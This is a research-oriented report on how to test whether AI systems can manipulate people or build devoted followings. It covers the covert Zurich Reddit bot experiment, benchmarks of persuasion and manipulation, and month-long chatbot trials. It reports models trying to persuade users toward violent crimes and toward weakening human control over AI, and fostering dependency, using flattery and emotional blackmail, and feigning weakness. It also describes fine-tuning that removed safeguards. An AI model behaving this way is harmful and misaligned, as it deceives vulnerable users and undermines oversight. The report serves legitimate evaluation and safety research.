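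Obtaining consent may reduce a study's realism less than researchers fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The covert arguments barely changed their views, but a single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect on people who knew the same things, so the knowledge alone had not made them hard to persuade. It is unknown whether such knowledge would make people harder to win over as followers.

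Researchers must also keep risks as small as possible and in proportion to the benefits. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their experiments. That kept any loss trivial, but testing whether people will make real sacrifices requires them to give up something they value.

Researchers normally exclude vulnerable people from risky trials, though these people may be the most likely to become followers. Suppose 5% of adults are in some kind of crisis and 20% of them would become followers, compared with 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 adults, 100 of the 500 in crisis would become followers, as would 95 of the other 9,500. Researchers who screened out people in crisis would measure a rate of 1%, when the true rate is almost 2%.

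Finally, participants must be free to leave at any time without penalty. Many lasting communes made it hard to leave, but a trial must not do this, so it can measure loyalty only among people who are free to go. Pay can also interfere with that freedom, so participants who quit should keep what they have earned.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

One research team got around these constraints by secretly testing people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. People there post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

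In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich asked a faculty ethics committee to review four studies, one of which would use chatbots in online forums. According to the university's account, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rules.

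The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says the committee approved the study. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that the approval covered arguments based on values, and that the team later switched to personalized replies but never sought approval for the change.

From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-powered accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team had randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In the third, a model trained on successful replies imitated the forum's style.

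Some accounts also used invented identities to support their arguments, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content, so a person presumably approved these.

Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and style-matched ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The comparison with humans is weak, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. The analysis also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), however, reports that Reddit's defenses hid 21 of the team's original 34 accounts from other users within two weeks.

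When the researchers finally told the moderators about the experiment, the moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to stop the paper. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university called the insights important and the risks minimal.

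The moderators told the forum about the study on April 26, 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that they permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

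The researchers argued in their defense that people who have consented can't show how they would behave when unaware of persuasion, as they would be with a malicious actor. That is a fair scientific point, but it doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators. The moderators said they would have refused, but that doesn't excuse the researchers for not asking. The moderators also told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. Velez and colleagues have since tested covert persuasion on people who knew they were in a study, though on a different scale and topic.

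It is unclear how much harm the experiment did. One moderator told Ho that he felt violated. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Evaluators of followings should take this seriously, because a covert test can damage the ties between members, which are part of what they want to measure.

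In 2014 Facebook drew similar criticism for secretly altering thousands of users' news feeds to see whether friends' positive or negative posts affected their moods. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Facebook defended the study's purpose but later admitted it had conducted it the wrong way. Unlike the Zurich team, which invented people, Facebook changed which real posts users saw. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) complains in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that companies cite such scandals when they restrict outside research, while continuing to experiment on their own users.

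### What would make a trial defensible

If a team wants an AI organizer to lead volunteers for twelve weeks, the cause should be one that would do no damage even if the organizer succeeded far more than expected, such as cleaning up a river. This safeguard reduces realism more than any other, because people who pick up litter for an AI system might refuse to do anything wrong for it.

Participants should know that the organizer is an AI system and may try to influence them. The team can withhold some details until the end. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew that they would talk with a chatbot that mimicked human behavior, but learned its conversational strategies only in a final interview. Disclosure rules out testing AI personas that pose as people. Tests of the other threats lose much less realism, since users of a companion app already know they are talking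 to an AI.

The team should limit the length of the trial and cap what members can give at perhaps five hours a week and £50 in total. The caps also limit what the trial can measure, because if 30 of 100 members reach £50, the team knows only that each would have given at least that much. Refunding the donations afterwards reduces the harm without lowering what members thought they were paying, though a refund can't restore a holiday that someone skipped.

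Screening at the start misses people who get into difficulty later. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, measured depression, loneliness and social anxiety repeatedly, gave participants a psychologist's contact details and let them pause or quit. It recorded no adverse events. An independent monitor should see such measurements and have the power to end the trial. But members who know someone is reading their messages may hold back, and a monitor who steps in may change the group, as Festinger's observers changed Dorothy Martin's group.

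The team should write its stopping rules before it sees any data, because it will be tempted to continue if the results look promising. Some rules can end the organizer's contact with any person who, for example, misses work for the cause or reports suicidal thoughts. Others can stop the whole trial. Suppose that 2% of 500 members, or about 10 people, would normally become seriously depressed within twelve weeks. Stopping at 18 cases would end a harmless trial only about 1% of the time, but would detect a doubling of the rate only about 70% of the time. A lower threshold would detect more harm but also stop more harmless trials.

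If a trial stops early, the team loses data from the later weeks, when devotion might have grown or faded. But if the monitor ends a trial because members are giving up too much for the organizer, the team should report that as evidence of capability, not as a failed study.

Ending contact gradually conflicts with the withdrawal test, which works best when the organizer disappears at once. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that sadness at the end of conversations rose in the last week, as participants faced losing daily access. The trial had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring. An organizer could reduce contact over three weeks while human staff remain available. The team would then learn how members cope with a planned goodbye, which may be easier than a sudden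 shutdown.

Researchers should also check on participants several months later, because even surveys can have unintended effects. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which asking people about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%, though the effect mostly vanished when the questions offered another explanation. Follow-up can also make the study less realistic, because a questionnaire about the river group may remind a lapsed member to go back.

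### Whether debriefing can undo an attachment

Debriefing works best on false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, an explanation and then a quiz, which should be enough to convince someone that an investment fund never existed. Milgram's volunteers could likewise learn that the shocks were fake.

People can become attached to an AI system without holding a false belief about it. Kirk's participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and some were still sad to lose it. Reminding them would probably not have helped, and learning that researchers had tuned a companion's warmth for an experiment may even hurt. No study cited here has tested whether debriefing reduces attachment. A team could test this with little extra effort by randomly varying when it debriefs participants and measuring how much they miss the system.

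Until someone has done that, researchers should assume that debriefing corrects participants' beliefs without changing their feelings, and should plan for support as well as explanation. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which interviewed people attached to AI companions, prepared local resources for participants and let community moderators review the questions beforehand. Members of a group trial can also keep the friends they made, provided they know who was human.

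### Who answers for people whom participants recruit

Participants may recruit friends who haven't consented to the study. In the earlier example, 100 members eventually brought in about 108 others. In a trial, the researchers would have caused those recruits to be exposed to the AI, so the researchers and their institution should be responsible for that exposure, even though members sent the invitations.

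When participants invite friends, the invitations could lead to a page run by the research team, where the friends learn about the trial and decide whether to join. The team can count everyone who reaches the page but let only those who consent meet the organizer. The consent form will deter some people, so the count of arrivals will overstate recruitment and the count of members will understate it. The trial can also affect relatives who never consented, such as a husband whose wife now spends every evening on the group. Families need a phone number for complaints, and the monitor should treat their complaints as possible grounds for stopping the trial.

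An institution also has to accept responsibility in writing before the trial starts. After the Reddit experiment, the University of Zurich said that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had begun the study only after leaving the university in September 2024. The canton's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or individuals had done the research, and the people on the forum had no clear answer either.

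Communities, as well as individuals, need a say. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the Zurich team's comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to require community consultation and forbid impersonation in places where people deliberate.

### How much to publish

The moderators in the Zurich case argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar studies. The university replied that suppressing the work would be out of proportion to its importance. The paper was withheld, but the draft had already circulated, Retraction Watch kept a copy, and the headline figures are still in use. Withholding the paper may have deterred imitators, but it also protected the findings from criticism, because without the data, nobody outside the team can check whether the 583 missing posts changed the result.

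Researchers who run ethical trials must also decide how much detail to release. Akbulut and colleagues made their test materials public, and Velez and colleagues printed their chatbot's full instructions. Publishing these details lets others check whether a weak result came from a weak model or weak instructions. It probably gives little help to a malicious operator, who could write instructions for a single persuasive conversation in an afternoon.

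A tested program for running a devoted group over several months would be much more useful to such a person, because the hard part is finding out what works. Researchers should publish the measures, consent forms, stopping rules, anonymized data and results, including failures. They should give the organizer's instructions and messages only to vetted outsiders who can rerun the trial. Only a small group could then check the work, which is a serious drawback if the system's developer picks its members. The team should therefore name the outsiders and decide what to withhold before it knows whether the organizer works.

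### Which designs are acceptable

| | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | An AI organizer recruits simulated users | No person can become attached or lose anything |
| Acceptable | A disclosed AI system makes a harmless request in one session, for a few dollars | Any loss is small and contact ends the same day |
| Acceptable | Researchers interview consenting users of companion apps | The researchers do not create the attachment |
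| Acceptable with safeguards | An AI organizer leads consenting adults in a harmless cause for weeks | Some may become attached or overcommitted, but a monitor can intervene |
| Acceptable with safeguards | The team withdraws the organizer | Distress is foreseeable, so members need warning and support |
| Acceptable with safeguards | Members invite their friends | Friends can consent before they meet the organizer |
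| Not acceptable | AI personas secretly join an existing community | Members can't refuse, and the damage extends to the whole community |
| Not acceptable | An organizer cuts members off from their families or claims divine authority | The method is itself abusive, and debriefing may not reverse it |
| Not acceptable | An organizer asks members to break the law or harm someone | The victims have not consented |
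| Not acceptable | Researchers seek out people in crisis to see whether they will become devoted | These people have the most to lose and may be least able to refuse |

The last row is the most disputable. Companies already sell companion chatbots to lonely people, and a ban on studying them would leave the effects on those users unknown. With a company's help, researchers could instead recruit consenting adults who already use its chatbot and randomly reduce the chatbot's relationship-seeking for half of them. This would expose nobody to more of the behavior than they had chosen. Some users would miss the warmer version, so this design also needs a monitor and a way to switch back.

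## Tests with simulated users

With simulated users, testers can try conversations that would be unethical with people, and run thousands of them cheaply. A typical test has five steps:

1. The testers write a persona for the simulated user, with a personality, a situation and often a starting belief.
2. They give the tested model a goal, such as persuading the user of a claim, or no goal at all.
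3. The two models exchange messages for a fixed number of turns.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and rates the tested model's behavior against written definitions.
5. The testers compare some of the ratings with human ones and average the results for each model.

With a goal, such a test measures what a model is willing to do on request. Without one, it comes closer to measuring propensity.

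### Attempts to persuade and manipulate

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade the user, not whether it succeeds. It covers 600 claims in six categories, from harmless facts to encouragement of serious crimes. GPT-4o plays a user whose belief in the claim is at most 20 out of 100, and the tested model is told to change the user's mind. GPT-4o also judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, and another model flags refusals.

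Every model tried to persuade the user of harmless claims. In the category that includes violence and human trafficking, GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 claims, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on around 30%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet refused almost every time. When the user asked for help with the same crimes, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests. Its safeguards evidently prevented it from helping with crimes much more reliably than from persuading people to commit them, as a violent movement's recruiter would want it to do.

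Another category covers requests to persuade people to weaken human control over AI. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3 and o4-mini refused them. Such persuasion resembles the threat of a misaligned system seeking human helpers, but the tested models were following instructions. Kowal and colleagues note that a misaligned system might instead build trust slowly to avoid detection.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for manipulation in more ordinary conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, unclear rules, public controversies, shopping and life plans. Each one describes the simulated user's weaknesses and gives the assistant a main objective hidden from the user. After four turns, the judge rates 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. The strategies include flattery, false urgency, invented facts and fostering dependency.

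Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, and the other nine models scored lower. GPT-5.4 was one of the nine despite having the second-highest general ability score of the models compared, so a very capable model need not be very manipulative. Dependency and emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns, so a four-turn test may miss much of the behavior that matters most for a following.

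Instructions had a large effect on DeepSeek V3.2. When Yue and colleagues told it to pursue outcomes such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, its dependency score rose by 0.70 points. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the score fell by 1.41 points. Neither instruction noticeably changed how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. Evaluators should therefore test a product with the instructions its company gives it.

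The CogManip total is hard to interpret because some of the strategies may be harmless. One of the most common was "strategic sandbagging", which roughly means feigning weakness to lower the user's guard. Simulated users resisted slightly more where models scored higher on it, and DeepSeek's score for it rose when the model had instructions to be objective. The judge may have counted honest modesty as sandbagging.

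### Encouraging companionship and delusions

*INTIMA* tests relationship-seeking with fixed messages instead of a simulated user. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum to define 31 user behaviors, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They turned these into 368 messages and had four models each reply once to every message. A judge model, Qwen-3, rated how far each reply encouraged companionship or set boundaries.

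All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least, with Claude 4 Sonnet and o3-mini in between. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship, but when users described loneliness or grief, it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3. Replies that presented the AI as better than human company were the rarest kind of encouragement. The models gave them most often to users who wrote about intimacy or vulnerability, the users such replies could harm most.

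Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, tests whether a model reinforces users' delusions. Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, some involving conspiracy theories or mania. GPT-5 scores the tested model higher for disagreeing, calming the user or suggesting professional help, and lower for flattery, escalation or affirming delusions. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 had the best safety score when the test launched in 2025, at 87 out of 100. OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

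Claude 4 Sonnet scored below ChatGPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, but it did quite well with the different personas in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025). A test with one type of user can therefore give misleading results.

### How accurate the judge models are

Judge models are fairly good at yes-or-no questions. On a sample of APE replies, the judge agreed with the majority of three researchers 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66.

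Judges are much worse at fine distinctions. Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade at a randomly chosen level of intensity and had the judge guess the level. The judge was right 86% of the time when there were two possible levels, 58% with three and 2% with 100. These results are a reason to doubt small differences on CogManip's scale of 0 to 10. Averaging over 1,000 scenarios reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a judge that consistently mistakes modesty for manipulation.

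Human graders also disagree with each other. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade conversations based on Spiral-Bench. The two research assistants' ratings of individual behaviors correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. The definitions of these behaviors probably leave too much room for interpretation.

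Using several judges helps somewhat. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's measures with three language models as judges, each choosing low, medium or high. All three ratings differed in about 1.57% of cases, compared with 22% if the judges had chosen at random. But the models may share a bias, which their agreement would hide.

### Whether the ratings predict belief change

Even a judge that identifies manipulation correctly may not be able to tell whether it worked. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask a GPT-4o chatbot for everyday advice. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the transcripts with existing methods for detecting manipulation and rating persuasion:

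| What the method rated | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| Deception | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, by a method developed for courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| Mental manipulation | −0.022 |

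Only the correlation for overall persuasiveness was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. None of the methods came from APE, CogManip, INTIMA or Spiral-Bench, but those tests also rate a model's words, so they probably have the same weakness.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this correlation may come from knowing the starting rating, since someone who starts at 5 can hardly move down. The typical error was 20 to 22 points. Always guessing the average change would have been about as accurate, because the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22.

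Adding up tactics can also hide opposite effects. In Google DeepMind's experiments with people, Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear or guilt went with less belief change, while disparaging other people or groups went with more. (The model may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting, so these correlations don't show what caused what.)

Detecting manipulation can be useful even if it predicts little. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who saw a manipulative chatbot's tactics pointed out during the conversation moved 3.3 points toward its goal, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who did not. The warnings may have worked partly by making people distrust the chatbot in general. Adding warnings to an honest chatbot's replies would test this.

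### Whether simulated users behave like people

A simulated user can also change how the tested model behaves. Google DeepMind's synthetic dialogues contained more manipulative tactics than its real ones, and Akbulut and colleagues think the likely reason is that simulated participants interact differently from real ones. A test with simulated users could therefore overestimate how often people would encounter these tactics.

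Simulated users also keep talking when a person would stop. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, but kept messaging ChatGPT-5 throughout. This is a serious problem for research on followings, because one of the main things to measure is whether people leave.

One remedy is to use what real people wrote. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models 589 conversation histories from 18 people to continue. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the history included 350 more messages. Short tests may therefore miss failures that develop in long relationships. But replaying a history can't show how the person would have answered a different reply, and 18 people are too few to represent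 users in general.

### What a test over months would need

APE, CogManip and Spiral-Bench all end after a fixed number of turns, and their simulated users never interact with one another. Testing whether an AI system can build a following would require at least three additions to this kind of simulation.

The organizer and the users would need memory across sessions. A user should remember a promise the organizer broke three weeks ago, and the organizer should remember what it asked each user to do. The organizer would also have to keep pursuing its goal. In APE, models tried to persuade less often over ten turns as conversations drifted off topic, though Kowal and colleagues checked this only with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

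The test would also need a population of users who can talk to one another without the organizer. Testers could then measure the ties between them and see whether they recruit others, quarrel or warn each other. The population should include skeptics, and friends and relatives who never join.

Simulated users would need other things to do and the option to leave. Each simulated day, a user could contact the organizer, see friends, go to work, ignore everyone or quit. After twelve weeks, the testers could remove the organizer and continue the simulation to see how users behave without it.

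The results would depend on how readily the simulated users quit. If 1% of members leave each day, 43% remain after twelve weeks, compared with 8% if 3% leave each day. Testers could adjust the simulated users until a simulated human organizer loses members about as fast as real organizers do, then check the simulation against a real group they had not used for the adjustment. They should also repeat the test with different models playing the users, since 500 copies of one model may share habits and are not equivalent to 500 independent people.

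A test with simulated users would be most informative about a model's skills as an organizer. It could show whether the model introduces suitable users to each other, gives them workable tasks and remembers who is responsible for what. A model that confuses its members' names in a simulation would probably also confuse the names of real members.

### What these tests can settle

Tests with simulated users are best at showing what a model refuses and how that changes between versions. Kowal and colleagues report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that they disclosed their results to Google and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. With 100 claims, the margin of error on one score is about 10 points, so a 5-point drop could be chance, but the drop they report is large enough to be clear.

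Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o additional training designed to remove its safeguards, and its refusal rates on the most harmful topics fell from 10–40% to 0–3%. Tests for deliberate misuse should therefore examine a model both before and after such training.

A score applies only to the version and interface tested. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's chat interface with the programming interface (API) that most researchers use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

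Anthropic warns that published tests can also lose validity when their contents end up in training data, because a model may then do well on the test without behaving better elsewhere. Its tool Bloom reduces this problem by generating new tests for a chosen behavior. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores above do not rank current systems.

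Refusals are more informative than apparent successes. A model that reliably refuses to recruit for a violent cause, even after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, is unlikely to lead such a movement. But winning over every simulated user doesn't show that a real person would come back the next week or give up a Saturday at the model's request.

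## Controlled trials with human participants

Only trials with real people can measure how often users get bored with a chatbot, miss it when it is gone, or ignore its requests. The most useful trials for research on followings had participants talk to a chatbot for about a month, long enough for some attachment to form.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users while changing as little else as possible. Written instructions are a poor way to do this, because a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The team used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push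 the model's replies in a chosen direction:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The team trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. The trial applied the vector at five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. At 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 the vector had no effect.

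The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a chatbot at one of these strengths and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized whether they discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

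The trial tested an idea from addiction research, that "liking" (the pleasure an experience gives) can diverge from "wanting" (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them just as much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress (how sad participants felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over) and by whether participants intended to seek AI companionship in future.

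The table compares people who had a warm chatbot (0.5 or 1) with people who had a cold one (−0.5 or −1). All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.40 |
| Likeable | 5.44 |
| Helpful | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | 6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.34 |
| Relying on the chatbot | 2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal matters | 2.47 |
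| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | 14.48 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 4.93 |

The warm chatbots' advantage in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. About half of this drop came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, and the rest from people coming to like the cold ones more. Separation distress rose over the month in every group, and faster with warmer chatbots. So people came to want the warm chatbots more while liking them less. The jump in distress in the last week may partly reflect the loss of a paid daily task, but pay can't explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots, because everyone received the same wage.

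Attachment was strongest at 0.5 and weaker at 1, perhaps because people find it creepy when a chatbot claims to have had a childhood. A test that compared only a model's default behavior with the warmest possible version would have missed this peak. Ordinary products are fairly close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot would be at 0.28.

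Memory made little difference to most outcomes. In a shorter trial, *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. It found that personalized models did change how people sought advice and shared information.

The team also looked for behavior that would support the questionnaire results. At the end of the month, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest ones. Some of these goodbyes were probably out of politeness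 or curiosity.

Four weeks of conversations with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People felt a little better right after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

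Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell over the month while their wanting rose. This figure needs care because a change of any size counted. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so 28% would fit the pattern if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person fit the pattern.

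Increasing the strength of the steering vector made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, as well as warmer. In tests, this tendency rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some participants may therefore have become attached to a chatbot because it agreed with them. A developer who wants to reduce attachment would need to know whether warmth or agreement caused it.

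Each week, participants also discussed with the chatbot whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to continue the study. Kirk and colleagues plan to report those results separately. The results could show whether people give more when a chatbot they are attached to argues for donating, which matters more for a following than whether they feel sad.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine conditions combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended).

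Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could have caused both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have used it more.

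When time spent talking was held equal, the voice versions led to slightly less dependence than text. But people talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4. If an appealing voice creates dependence by keeping people talking longer, this comparison may understate its effect.

The two month-long trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence when people discussed personal topics than when they discussed whatever they liked. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, reliance on the chatbot was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed their emotional lives than among those who discussed politics. The different comparison groups may explain this, since people who can choose any topic will often choose a personal one, and few people turn to a chatbot for support after discussing politics with it.

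What I find most telling about this trial is how little people used the chatbot.

Participants used the AI system for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five minutes the researchers had asked for, and this hardly changed over the month. One person averaged almost 28 minutes. A following would have to come from people like that one, and we can learn almost nothing about them from a trial that reports averages.

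### Manipulation in a single conversation

Akbulut and colleagues studied far more people, but for only one conversation each. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that was instructed to manipulate them. Others discussed these topics with a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, or read one-sided information cards instead.

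A participant's belief "strengthened" if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale on the same side, and "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint. Participants then decided whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and whether to risk or give up some money. These are the odds ratios against the cards, with 95% confidence intervals:

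| Domain and outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy: signed a petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
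| Finance: belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: staked a bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
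| Health: gave up a bonus for a trial pack | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

After talking with the version of the model instructed to manipulate, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief about an investment and 59% did so about a supplement. Compared with the cards, however, the model looks far better at strengthening beliefs about investments (a ratio of 4.76) than about supplements (1.04). This is because the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people in finance but 58% in health, where they took the form of reviews from focus groups. An evaluator who reports how well an AI organizer did against a comparison group should therefore also report the comparison group's results.

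The effects on behavior were smaller than most of the effects on belief. About 40% of people signed a petition after either AI conversation, compared with 34% after the cards. About 15% donated, compared with 12%. Participants in India were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs on policy and health, but more likely to make commitments.

On policy, the version told to manipulate used far more manipulative cues than the other version, but the two did about equally well. On other topics, the instructions sometimes helped. In health, 55% of eligible participants flipped after talking with the version told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the other version. It is unclear whether the cues caused this difference, because the team counted cues only in the policy conversations. Those counts are also approximate, because the language model that identified the cues was right 95%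 of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

### How long the effects last

The best evidence on persistence comes from persuasion trials that contacted participants again later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Security Institute's study of 77,000 people. One month after talking with GPT-4o about a political issue, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in their views.

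A later study with a longer follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

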